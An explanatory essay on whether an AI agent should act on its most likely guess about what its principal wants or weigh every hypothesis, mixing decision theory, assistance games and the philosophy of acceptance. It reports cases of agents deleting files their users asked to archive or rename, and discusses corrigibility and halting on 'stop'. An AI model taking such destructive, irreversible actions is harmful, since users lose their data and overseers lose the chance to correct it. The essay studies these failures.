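# Should an AI agent commit to one best hypothesis about what its principal wants?

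## Two ways to act on a guess about what someone wants

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files, ordering goods or steering a robot arm, on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. The agent has only evidence of what its principal wants, usually a short instruction plus whatever it can observe. Several hypotheses about what the principal wants will tend to fit that evidence. The agent can pick the most likely hypothesis and do what would be best if it were true, or it can choose the action that does best on average across all the hypotheses, weighted by probability.

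A principal who tells an assistant to "clean up the old project files" may want it to delete the files, move them into an archive, or only give them consistent names. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, traced 31 cases (35.6 per cent) to phrases such as "clean up" or "only the final version", which led agents to delete originals or overwrite sources. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 76 of them, the agent pursued the wrong goal. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive, and another deleted files that its user had asked it to rename. Public reports cannot show how often agents make this mistake, because people don't report clean-ups that go well, but they do show that it happens.

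### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. If exactly one of the hypotheses must be true (a large assumption), the credences in them add up to 1. Suppose that, after reading the instruction, the assistant has credence 0.6 that the principal wants deletion, 0.3 that they want archiving and 0.1 that they want only renaming.

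New evidence changes these numbers by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

To update on new evidence, the agent multiplies its old credence in each hypothesis by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the assistant notices that the principal already keeps a folder named "archive", and the chance of finding such a folder is 0.2 if the principal wants deletion, 0.8 if archiving and 0.4 if renaming. Multiplying these by the old credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.12, 0.24 and 0.04, which add up to 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives new credences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so archiving has replaced deletion as the most likely hypothesis.

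The hard part in practice is estimating $P(e \mid h)$, the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. A language model can do this when the evidence is a sentence. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for puzzles in which a person might say "Can you pass me the red key?" with several red keys in view. For each possible goal, the assistant works out what a person with that goal would plan for the two of them, and a language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under that plan. The person's movements count as evidence in the same way. People can pursue one goal by many routes, so the robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) averages over a set of possible routes to each goal to estimate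 how probable an observed move was.

### The two policies

To choose an action, the agent needs payoffs as well as credences. A payoff is a number for how good an action would be for the principal under a given hypothesis. The payoffs in the table use an arbitrary scale, so only their proportions matter.

| Action | Principal wants deletion (0.6) | Principal wants archiving (0.3) | Principal wants renaming (0.1) | Expected value |
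|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −40 | −100 | −16 |
| Archive | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Rename | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |

Archiving the files works nearly as well as deleting them if the principal wanted them gone, because it clears the folder and the only drawback is that the files still take up disk space. But deleting them would do serious harm if the principal still uses them and only wanted tidier names.

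A best-hypothesis agent picks the hypothesis with the highest credence and then chooses the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. With $U(a,h)$ for the payoff of action $a$ under hypothesis $h$,

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h} P(h \mid e), \qquad a_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{a} U(a, h^{*}).$$

("Arg max" means whichever option makes the quantity largest.) A full-credence agent chooses the action with the highest expected value over all its hypotheses:

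$$a_{\text{full}} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid e)\,U(a,h).$$

The best-hypothesis agent gives its highest credence, 0.6, to the hypothesis that the principal wants deletion, so it compares only the payoffs in the first column and deletes. The full-credence agent computes an expected payoff of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-40) + 0.1 \times (-100) = -16$ for deleting, 8 for archiving and 1.9 for renaming, so it archives. Both agents have the same evidence, credences and payoffs, but the best-hypothesis agent ignores the −40 and the −100, and would still delete if the −100 were minus a million.

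In some problems, the two policies always choose the same action. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a game in which the player tries to find the one biased button among four, and only the right final pick counts as a success. The expected value of picking a button therefore equals the player's credence that it is biased, so the most likely button is also the best choice. If the file example scored 1 for matching the principal's intention and 0 for anything else, both policies would choose deletion, with an expected score of 0.6 against 0.3 and 0.1 for the other actions. The policies can choose differently when some mistakes are worse than others, or when one action serves several hypotheses reasonably well.

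Robots that share control with a person are constantly in the second situation. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes most earlier systems as "predict-then-act", meaning that they predict the user's single goal and then help with it. In its feeding task, a person steers a robot arm towards one of several bites of food on a plate. A predict-then-act method helped for only 31 per cent of the time on average, because it took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence it needed to start. The paper's own method weighs all the bites by how likely each is to be the goal and chooses the action with the best expected result. It turns the fork the right way and moves it towards the food at once, which helps whichever bite the person wants.

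Predict-then-act waits until confidence passes a threshold before it acts. The best-hypothesis policy, as defined above, has no threshold, so the file assistant deletes at a confidence of 0.6. A policy that weighs every goal can also hold back. When the robot's hand is exactly between two targets, no movement helps with both, and the method of Javdani and colleagues gives no assistance until one goal becomes more likely than the other. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) derives a similar pattern for a robot that blends its own motion with the user's. The robot's best share of control shrinks as its uncertainty grows, provided that extra help gains more for the true goal than for the average candidate goal.

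### Assistance games

Much of the theory of full-credence agents uses a model called an assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a human values paperclips and staples in a proportion the robot doesn't know. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot infers that paperclips carry between none and a third of the total weight, with an average of a sixth. The robot then does best to make 90 staples, which are worth 75 on average, against 50 for the even split. The paper also proves that some optimal pair of strategies lets the robot choose using only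 the current state and its current credences, so it can discard the history of what it saw but must keep the whole distribution. Early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the two players repeat many times.

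### When the agent is wrong

If the principal wants deletion, the best-hypothesis agent scores 10 and the full-credence agent scores 8, losing 2 by hedging. The full-credence agent scores 50 more if the principal wants archiving and 102 more if the principal wants renaming. Weighting these differences by the credences gives the full-credence agent an expected advantage of $-1.2 + 15 + 10.2 = 24$, which is the gap between −16 and 8. All of this advantage comes from the 40 per cent of cases in which the most likely hypothesis is false.

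Those cases are also why the principal's supervision is useful. An agent that already understood the intention correctly would gain nothing by checking it and would not need correction. Three kinds of behaviour matter because the agent may be wrong.

Information-seeking means acting to learn something before the main decision. The assistant might look up when anyone last opened the files, or just ask. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* picks out situations in which people with different goals would make different next moves, because a move made there reveals the most about their goals.

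Deference means doing what the principal decides, even when that conflicts with the agent's own estimate. For example, if the assistant recommends archiving but the principal tells it to delete, it deletes.

An agent is corrigible if it does not resist correction, alteration or shutdown. For example, if the principal presses "stop" halfway through the job, a corrigible assistant halts and has not set up a background process to finish the work. The off-switch game is a formal model of this situation. An agent can be corrigible without being deferential, since it might decline to delete the files and still let the principal halt or reprogram it.

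Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. When agents handle files, people often interfere too late to prevent damage. Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss and another 29 per cent involved damage that took substantial effort to repair.

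### Three meanings of "committing"

People who object to an agent's committing to a hypothesis can have quite different things in mind.

The mildest form of commitment is acting on one hypothesis while keeping credences in the others. This is all that the definition of a best-hypothesis agent requires, and it is close to what philosophers call acceptance, which means adopting a premise for action whether or not one believes it. The game-playing agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) works this way, though its hypotheses are about the rules of a game, not a person's wishes. It plans with its most probable theory, but it keeps 20 candidate theories and explores where they disagree. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "commit" in much the same sense. Its shopping and film-recommendation assistant spreads its credence over 300 candidate items and asks questions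 to narrow them down. It commits when it stops asking and presents the most probable item. It does this once that item's credence reaches 0.8 and little uncertainty remains among the rest, or when it runs out of candidates or turns. If the user rejects the item before the last turn, the assistant updates its credences and continues the conversation.

Committing can also mean forgetting the alternatives, so that the chosen hypothesis has credence 1 and the others have 0. Bayes' rule multiplies each credence by a likelihood, so a credence of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. Suppose the file assistant has deleted one file when the principal writes "wait, I still need those", and that this message has probability 0.05 if the principal wanted deletion and 0.9 under either other hypothesis. An assistant that kept its credences lowers its credence in deletion from 0.6 to about 0.08 and raises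 its credence in archiving to about 0.69. An assistant that forgot the alternatives keeps credence 1 in deletion, however often the principal protests. The system of Ling and colleagues also does a little of this forgetting. It permanently removes any candidate that contradicts the user's answer, so misreading an answer can eliminate the right item.

The remaining sense is refusing to reconsider. The agent may keep all its credences up to date but never revisit its choice of action. For example, the assistant's credence in deletion falls to 0.08, but it keeps deleting files. A full-credence agent can have this fault too, if it computes expected values once, starts archiving and never computes them again. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues did reconsider. It built the walls of a house too tall, but when the human player broke one of the surplus blocks, it inferred the correct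 height and broke the rest itself.

An argument against one of these may not apply to the others. "It will never listen" is a good objection to an agent that forgets, and "it will plough on regardless" is a good objection to one that refuses to reconsider. Neither applies to a best-hypothesis agent that keeps its credences and chooses again after every message. The −16 does apply to that agent, because it deletes the files before it learns more, and if there is no backup, learning more won't restore them.

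Weighing every hypothesis by its credence does not guarantee that the principal can correct the agent in time, either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two block shapes. The robot weighs both shapes by credence and assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone. At the crucial point, the one placement that makes sense for the person's real goal also makes sense for the other shape, so it is weak evidence and raises a credence of 0.3 in the right shape only to about 0.46. A robot that starts with more than two thirds of its credence on the wrong shape will therefore build the wrong shape whatever the person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot still weigh both shapes by credence, but treat each placement as something the person chose partly to inform the robot.

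## Accepting a hypothesis compared with believing it

The file assistant has a credence of 0.6 that its principal wants the old project files deleted, but under the best-hypothesis policy it reasons as though its credence were 1. Philosophers call this accepting the proposition. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief in a 1989 article and a book, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), and argued that either can occur without the other.

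For Cohen, a belief is a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers the matter. It comes in degrees, from an inkling to a feeling of certainty, and nobody can produce one at will. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, remarks that if he tried to believe on the spot that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he "wouldn't know what button to push". Acceptance is voluntary. Someone who accepts a proposition adopts a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do, whether or not it feels true. Cohen gives the example of a lawyer who, for professional purposes, accepts that her client is not guilty and argues from that premise without believing it. *Mind and Supermind* (2004) interprets Cohen's definition of acceptance as a commitment to a policy of action.

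In Cohen's account, acceptance has no degrees, and someone who accepts several propositions also accepts anything they recognize as following from them. By contrast, a person can believe the premises of an argument without believing its conclusion.

Alston gives an example from American football that is close to the best-hypothesis policy. The captain of a defensive team has to guess the other side's next play. Based on his experience of the opposing quarterback, he judges that a plunge through the middle is most likely. He therefore accepts that this is coming and lines up his players to meet it, even though he doesn't feel sure.

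The assistant's credences resemble beliefs in Cohen's sense, if we set aside whether a program feels anything. They come in degrees, and Bayes' rule sets them regardless of what the assistant might prefer. When the assistant follows the best-hypothesis policy, it accepts that the principal wants the files deleted, though its credence in this stays at 0.6. If it also accepts that the backup folder contains copies of unwanted files, it may infer that it should delete those too. The principal would then be unable to recover the files because the assistant relied on a premise it considered only 60% likely.

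For Cohen, acceptance is a policy that lasts until the agent drops it. Accepting a proposition requires no particular confidence in it, so an agent could still accept a hypothesis after its credence in that hypothesis had fallen to 0.08. An agent built this way needs a further rule connecting acceptance to credence. How probable a hypothesis should be before an agent accepts it is a separate question.

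### Accepting something in one context

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that a person can reasonably accept a proposition in one context and not in another where it is just as relevant. Belief doesn't vary with context in this way. It would be very odd to believe in one context, but not in another, that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun.

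In his main example, Bratman is planning a construction project and has to decide whether he can afford to do it all at once. Each subcontractor can give him only a range of possible costs. He takes it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range, and checks whether he has enough money. If someone offered him a bet on the actual total, he would instead try to guess the true figure.

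In another example, a close friend is accused of a terrible crime. The evidence against him is strong, but he insists he is innocent. Loyalty may make it reasonable to take his innocence for granted when deciding whom to invite to dinner, but not when sitting on the jury. Bratman also describes a soldier who writes in a morning letter that he doubts he will survive the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield assuming he will be alive to make it.

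Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, lists five practical pressures that Bratman thinks can justify accepting something. Acceptance can simplify reasoning, guard against the worse of two errors, help people cooperate, honour a special relationship, or supply an assumption that planning needs to begin. Bratman concedes that the simplification cases alone do not show that acceptance differs from belief. For the file assistant, the most important pressure is that one error would be worse than the other. Lynch, in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, argues that how bad an error would be probably affects what people accept, not what they believe.

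Deleting files that the principal wanted archived is a far worse mistake than archiving files that they wanted deleted. A file assistant that reasoned like Bratman's builder would therefore accept, while handling the files, that the principal wants them archived, even though its credence in that is only 0.3. It would archive them, as the full-credence agent does. Its credences would not change, and it would rely on them again in other contexts, such as forecasting how much disk space the clean-up will free.

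Acceptance, as Bratman describes it, therefore supports the best-hypothesis policy less than one might expect, because that policy chooses its premise by probability alone and the builder does not. Choosing a premise out of caution can also lead to a worse action. Deletion would do the most harm if the principal only wants renaming. An assistant that accepted that hypothesis would rename the files, for an expected payoff of 1.9, when archiving them has an expected payoff of 8.

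### Supposition, pretence and scientific theories

An agent that accepts a proposition is prepared to act on it. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence, and Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, compares it with imagination. Lennertz can imagine that gravity doesn't apply to him, but he can't accept it, because he couldn't make decisions and act on that basis.

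The full-credence agent supposes, in turn, each hypothesis about what the principal wants and considers how each action would turn out if that hypothesis were true. It can do this without accepting any of them as its premise. An assistant that demonstrates a clean-up on dummy files is closer to pretending, because it goes through the steps of deleting files without being prepared to delete any real ones.

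Philosophers use "acceptance" in different ways. Robert Stalnaker used it in 1984 for a broad class of attitudes that includes belief, presumption and supposition, so in his sense the full-credence agent briefly accepts every hypothesis it considers. Alston uses the term more narrowly than Cohen and thinks that accepting a proposition takes a more positive attitude than adopting it as a working hypothesis. The football captain could line up his players on a mere assumption about the next play. This distinction makes no difference to an agent's choices, because the captain would line up his players the same way whether he accepted the proposition or only assumed it.

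Philosophers of science also speak of accepting a theory. In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) takes this to mean believing that the theory is empirically adequate, or right about everything observable, and committing to work within it. A scientist who accepts a theory uses it to design experiments and expects new theories to be compatible with it, but can stay agnostic about whatever nobody can observe. In van Fraassen's example, people see the objects that light illuminates but never the light itself, so someone could use a theory of light without believing that light exists.

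He separates acceptance from belief partly by the reasons that count for each. If someone believed in angels only because the idea was comforting, we would think something had gone wrong, since comfort doesn't make angels any likelier to exist. A theory's simplicity, or how much it explains, doesn't make it likelier to be true either, but is a good reason to make it part of the science one accepts.

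Van Fraassen's acceptance thus includes a belief, which Cohen's does not require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that van Fraassen's acceptance also comes in degrees. The file assistant could hardly accept the deletion hypothesis in van Fraassen's sense, because it would have to believe that everything its principal will observably say and do fits with wanting the files deleted. It has a credence of 0.4 in hypotheses under which the principal will probably complain.

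### Belief that gives way when a mistake would be costly

Cohen thinks that using a proposition as a premise belongs to acceptance, whereas Alston thinks that being ready to reason from a proposition is part of believing it. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, build a theory of belief on an idea similar to Alston's. They say that an agent treats a proposition as true when it evaluates its options by the same procedure it would use conditional on the proposition being true.

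They illustrate this with Renzo, who has to return a DVD before the shop closes. One train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, in which case he will pay a $5 fine. An express costs $3 and will get him there in time. He compares an expected cost of $4.50 with a cost of $3 and takes the express. He could also have included the 1-in-10,000 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another, which would have made the expected costs $4.5002 and $3.0003. He would still have taken the express, but he would no longer have been treating it as true that the scanner will accept his ticket.

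Ross and Schroeder propose that believing something involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true when reasoning, partly because nobody could reason about every remote possibility. Awareness that acting on a mistake would have serious consequences can override this disposition.

In one pair of their cases, Hannah tells Sarah that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter. In the first case, a friend without allergies asks for almond butter, and Sarah offers her that sandwich. In the second, the guest is Sarah's nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy. Sarah knows there is also a peanut butter sandwich in the fridge and can't tell it from the almond butter by looking, so she gives him a tuna sandwich instead. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same in both cases.

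According to a rival theory, believing something just means having enough credence in it to make acting on it rational, so Sarah would lose her belief when the nephew arrived. Ross and Schroeder find this hard to accept, because it implies that someone very confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam would stop believing it the moment a stranger invited her to stake her life on it for a penny. On their theory, she keeps the belief, and the stakes only stop her from relying on it.

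They also hold that a belief is rational only if the evidence significantly favours it over its negation, and the assistant's 0.6 against 0.4 is a doubtful case. Suppose that more evidence raises its credence in deletion to 0.96, leaving 0.03 for archiving and 0.01 for renaming. The assistant now believes that its principal wants the files deleted, and it treats this as true when it forecasts next week's free disk space. When it decides what to do with the files, the harm a mistake could do is salient and overrides its disposition to treat the belief as true, so it goes back to its credences. Deleting has an expected payoff of 7.4 and archiving 8, so it archives. The assistant keeps both its belief and its credences, having followed the best-hypothesis policy for the low-stakes forecast and the full-credence policy for the high-stakes decision about the files.

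This works only if the assistant notices the danger. While it assumes the principal wants deletion, it doesn't consider the outcomes that make deletion dangerous. Sarah is protected because she already knows about the allergy, but an assistant would need a warning that doesn't depend on its working hypothesis, such as a check for whether an action is reversible.

### Whether acceptance is a separate state

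Paglieri doubts that acceptance is needed to explain Bratman's examples. The builder believes that costs at the top of the range are unlikely but possible, and that they would put him in deep financial trouble, which he wants to avoid. That is enough to explain his caution. In the example of the accused friend, the beliefs about his guilt can stay the same while the aims change from loyalty at the dinner party to a true verdict in court. The soldier wants to do his duty and thinks that despair would keep him from it.

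Paglieri says much the same of van Fraassen's notion of acceptance, which he breaks down into beliefs and commitments, though he grants that it is a useful shorthand. He doubts that Bratman's notion is useful even as shorthand, because nobody has specified which combinations of beliefs and goals it would stand for.

Paglieri's builder looks a lot like a full-credence agent that uses rough probabilities instead of exact ones. Similarly, if the assistant archives the files, its credences and payoffs explain why it didn't delete them, and saying it "accepted" anything adds nothing to that explanation.

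The explanation fails for an assistant that deletes them. Its credences and payoffs together favour archiving, so they explain the deletion only if we add that the assistant used just one column of the table. We can test for this by making the payoffs under the other hypotheses much worse, since only an agent that weighs them will eventually switch. So for agents that follow the two formulas, acceptance makes a real difference to how they decide, even when they choose the same action.

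It is harder to say whether people have such a state, because another belief can usually explain their behaviour. Paglieri himself suggests that the builder might just believe in being prudent whenever something important is at stake.

Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, thinks that people can accept what they don't believe. They keep the belief but block its usual effects on reasoning and action, and substitute other responses. She calls this gating, and argues that it uses the same mental mechanisms as controlling one's response to an emotion. A parent might believe that his child is lying about something serious but decide to accept the child's word. He then has to catch every thought and plan that the belief would normally influence, which takes effort, and he may slip when he is tired or distracted. Gating also works on states of uncertainty, so in principle it could block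 the effects of a credence of 0.6. An AI assistant's gating could fail if one part of it used the accepted hypothesis while another part still used the credences.

Paglieri keeps a form of acceptance. He proposes that accepting *p* is always short for accepting "*p* if *q*", which means being disposed to act on *p* when one believes *q*. Believing *p*, by contrast, means being disposed to act on it whatever the circumstances. He challenges critics to find one case of acceptance that neither depends on circumstances nor amounts to belief.

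For the file assistant, *q* might be that a working backup exists. The assistant would then be disposed to act as though the principal wanted deletion if it believed there was a backup. It has this disposition in every context, but acts on it only when the condition holds. If the assistant learns that last night's backup failed, it immediately stops acting on the deletion hypothesis, even though its credence in that hypothesis hasn't changed. Paglieri's account is more definite than Cohen's or Bratman's about when an acceptance stops guiding action, because the stopping condition is part of what the agent accepts.

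### Accepting a probability

Lennertz argues that people can also accept that something has a particular probability. He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga about evidence too thin to support an exact credence. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow spans 10 to 80 per cent. They are offered two bets in quick succession. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But a person who uses 80 per cent for the first bet expects to lose $5 on it, and if they then use 10 per cent for the second, they expect to lose $7.50. They turn down both, which Elga considers irrational.

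Sarah Moss, another philosopher, replied that people in this position identify with one exact credence when they act. Lennertz holds that identifying with a credence of *n* means accepting that the probability is *n*. The person still has the imprecise credence, much as the lawyer still has the belief. Switching between 10 and 80 per cent during one decision would defeat the purpose of accepting either figure, but a new inquiry can justify a new figure.

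An instruction as vague as "clean up the old project files" may not support a credence of exactly 0.6. Suppose the assistant can only place its credence in deletion between 0.4 and 0.9, and divides the rest three to one between archiving and renaming. Archiving then has an expected payoff of 8 whichever figure the assistant accepts, and no other action does better, so it can accept 0.6. If the range were 0.9 to 0.99, the choice of figure would determine whether it archived or deleted the files, because deleting has an expected payoff of 3.5 at 0.9 and 9.35 at 0.99. A full-credence agent can therefore make a commitment too, to a set of probabilities, and still weigh every hypothesis.

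The probability an agent accepts can also determine whether it asks for help. In another of Lennertz's cases, someone knows that their team's chance of having won last night is either 99 per cent or 1 per cent, but can't work out which. A correct guess pays $100, and for $20 they can phone a friend who knows the result. If they accept 99 per cent, guessing is worth $99 on average and phoning $80, so they guess. If they accept 50 per cent, guessing is worth $50, so they phone. Lennertz finds it natural to accept 50 per cent, although the evidence allows only 99 or 1 per cent.

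An agent can therefore act on one hypothesis about its principal without being certain of it. The file assistant could delete the files on the premise that its principal wants them gone, and truthfully tell the principal that it was only 60 per cent sure. This would not be inconsistent, but the expected payoff of deleting is still −16. On Bratman's account, the harm done by a mistake would be a reason to start from a different premise.

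## How probable a hypothesis must be before it is accepted

The best-hypothesis policy sets no minimum credence, so an agent choosing among a hundred hypotheses might accept one at a credence of 0.02. An obvious fix is to make the agent wait until some hypothesis is probable enough.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a question about outright belief, the all-or-nothing attitude of taking something to be true. In 1992 Richard Foley gave the name "Lockean thesis" to a simple answer that he found hinted at in John Locke. One should believe a proposition $A$ exactly when one's credence in it reaches some threshold $t$:

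$$\text{believe } A \iff P(A) \ge t, \qquad \tfrac12 < t < 1.$$

An agent can use the same rule for acceptance. With a threshold of 0.9, the file assistant would accept none of its three hypotheses, but it would accept that the principal wants the files either deleted or archived, because those two credences add up to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.95, it would not accept even that and would need another way to choose an action.

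### The lottery and the preface

It seems reasonable to expect that the claims a reasoner takes to be true could all be true together (consistency), and that the reasoner accepts whatever follows from them (closure under logic). Dellsén's *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* calls these two requirements Deductive Cogency.

Closure has two parts. If $A$ entails $B$, anyone who accepts $A$ should accept $B$. And anyone who accepts both $A$ and $B$ should accept "$A$ and $B$". A threshold fits the first part well, because $B$ is at least as probable as anything that entails it. But it conflicts with the second, because two propositions can each meet the threshold while their conjunction falls below it. For example, two independent propositions with a credence of 0.95 each have a credence of only about 0.90 together. *Cut-off points for the rational believer* (Lissia, 2022) reports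 the usual view that nobody can satisfy both full closure and the Lockean thesis, and two well-known paradoxes show why.

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose a request has 100 equally likely readings, exactly one of which is right, and the agent's threshold is 0.95. Its credence that the first reading is wrong is 0.99, so it accepts that the first reading is wrong, and it accepts the same about each of the others. By closure, it then accepts that all 100 readings are wrong, although it is certain that one of them is right. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so closure would also have the agent accept any other claim, such as that the principal wants the whole disk wiped. A higher threshold only raises the number of equally likely readings needed to produce the contradiction, from 20 at 0.95 to 1,000 at 0.999.

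David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) concerns an author who has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but who knows from experience that some mistake has probably survived. An agent gets into the same position on a long job. Suppose the clean-up takes 50 steps, each of which depends on a separate assumption, such as that a certain folder belongs to the old project. The assumptions are independent and the agent has a credence of 0.98 in each, so it accepts them all. By closure it accepts that the whole job rests on true assumptions. The probability of that is

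$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

On average, one of the 50 assumptions will be false. With 149 such assumptions, the probability that at least one is false exceeds 0.95, so the agent accepts each assumption individually while also accepting that at least one of them is false.

The preface paradox is a more practical worry than the lottery paradox. Few requests resemble a fair lottery, but plenty of ordinary jobs require many small assumptions.

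### How the list of hypotheses affects the answer

Which hypothesis is most likely also depends on how finely the hypotheses are divided. Suppose someone rewrites the file assistant's list to separate three reasons for wanting the files deleted: to free disk space, to make the folder easier to search, or to stop colleagues from opening old drafts. Each of these gets a credence of 0.2, while archiving still has 0.3 and is now the most likely hypothesis. The best-hypothesis agent therefore archives the files instead of deleting them, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

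It is luck that archiving is the better action. If the list divided deletion into twelve versions and archiving into six, each with a credence of 0.05, renaming would come first with 0.1, and the agent would rename the files for an expected payoff of 1.9. Whoever writes the list can put any hypothesis with a credence above 0 at the top by splitting its rivals finely enough. An agent that writes its own list could do this accidentally by thinking of more ways to delete files than to rename them.

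The full-credence agent doesn't have this problem. If the payoffs are the same whatever the reason for deletion, the three versions each contribute 2 to the expected payoff of deleting, which adds up to the same 6 as before. The Lockean thesis isn't affected either, since "the principal wants deletion, for whatever reason" has a credence of 0.6 on both lists.

Philosophers who want to keep closure find it hard to avoid making acceptance depend on the question the agent is asking, where a question amounts to a list of possible answers. In *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, Kelly and Lin prove a series of "trivialization theorems" against requiring acceptance to be the same for every question. An agent that accepted only what was certain would meet that requirement, but it would accept almost nothing about its principal.

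### One threshold for every decision

Keefe (2024) observes that any threshold short of 1 seems arbitrary, because nobody could explain why it should be 0.75 and not 0.749. Engineers routinely use arbitrary numbers, so this alone would not rule out a fixed threshold for an agent. A more serious difficulty is that different decisions need different thresholds.

Let $p$ be the assistant's credence that the principal wants the files deleted, and divide the rest three to one between archiving and renaming, as in the original example. The expected payoff of deleting is

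$$10p - 40 \times 0.75(1-p) - 100 \times 0.25(1-p) = 65p - 55.$$

Archiving has an expected payoff of 8 whatever $p$ is, so deleting is better only when $65p - 55 > 8$. This requires $p$ to exceed $63/65$, or about 0.97.

The fraction has a simple meaning. If the principal does want deletion, deleting gains 2 over archiving. If not, it loses 63 on average. When an agent gains $G$ by being right and loses $L$ by being wrong, compared with its best alternative, it should act on the hypothesis only if

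$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

Now suppose there is a backup. Deleting then scores 4 if the principal wanted archiving and 0 if they wanted renaming. A mistaken deletion scores only 5 less than archiving on average, so the threshold falls to $5/7$, or about 0.71. An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.95 does badly in both situations. It deletes at a credence of 0.96 when there is no backup and archiving would be better. It also refuses to delete at 0.9 when there is a backup, even though deleting has an expected payoff of 9.3 and archiving has 8.

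Even the correct threshold for a single decision depends on where the remaining credence lies. If all of it is on archiving, the threshold for deletion is $50/52$, or about 0.962. If all of it is on renaming, the threshold is $102/104$, or about 0.981. So if two assistants have the same payoffs and are both 97 per cent sure that their principals want deletion, only the one whose remaining credence is on archiving should delete.

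### Thresholds that move with the stakes

A natural response is to raise the threshold when mistakes would matter more. This is one form of pragmatic encroachment, the thesis that practical matters can affect what it is rational to believe even when they have no bearing on whether it is true. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, give a familiar example about a train from Boston. A stranger's remark that the train makes all the little stops seems enough for a relaxed holidaymaker to believe it, but not for someone whose career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly.

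An assistant whose threshold varies with the decision could accept the deletion hypothesis at a probability of 0.9 when forecasting disk space and require more than 63/65 before deleting anything. It would choose correctly, but to calculate the second threshold it has to know the payoffs of both actions under all three hypotheses and how its remaining credence is divided between the other two. By then it has done most of the full-credence agent's calculation, so accepting a hypothesis saves it very little work.

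Simulations also count against a simple threshold rule. In *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, Huang (2022) compared agents that form beliefs from credences and act on them under time pressure. Some had a fixed threshold for belief, and others adjusted theirs to the stakes. Some spread their credences over every possibility, while others tracked only a limited set, in one version the four most probable at the start. Huang assessed both speed and accuracy, and the ranking of the agents changed with the difficulty of the task and the stakes. A strategy that did well everywhere would have to combine several of these methods, and Huang concludes that it would be too complicated to streamline anyone's reasoning. An agent that faces only one kind of decision might still manage with a simple threshold rule.

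#### Evidence that lowers the credence

Ganson, in *Great Expectations*, is sympathetic to pragmatic encroachment but denies that belief is just credence above a threshold, even a threshold that moves. In one of her cases, Sherlock knows that exactly one of 10,000 people on a cruise ship committed a murder. They are all lawyers except a chef and a plumber named Joe. Sherlock's credence that either Joe or a lawyer did it is 0.9999. He still can't take that as a premise and send the chef home, because the same reasoning would clear every suspect.

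Sherlock then finds bloodstained plumbing tools in a chamber that hardly anyone but a plumber could enter. His credence that Joe did it rises to 0.999. The chef could have got in more easily than the lawyers, so his credence that either Joe or a lawyer did it falls slightly, to 0.9991. Yet he can now reasonably accept that one of them did it and let the chef go. The stakes haven't changed and his credence has fallen, so a threshold can't explain why he can accept this now but couldn't before.

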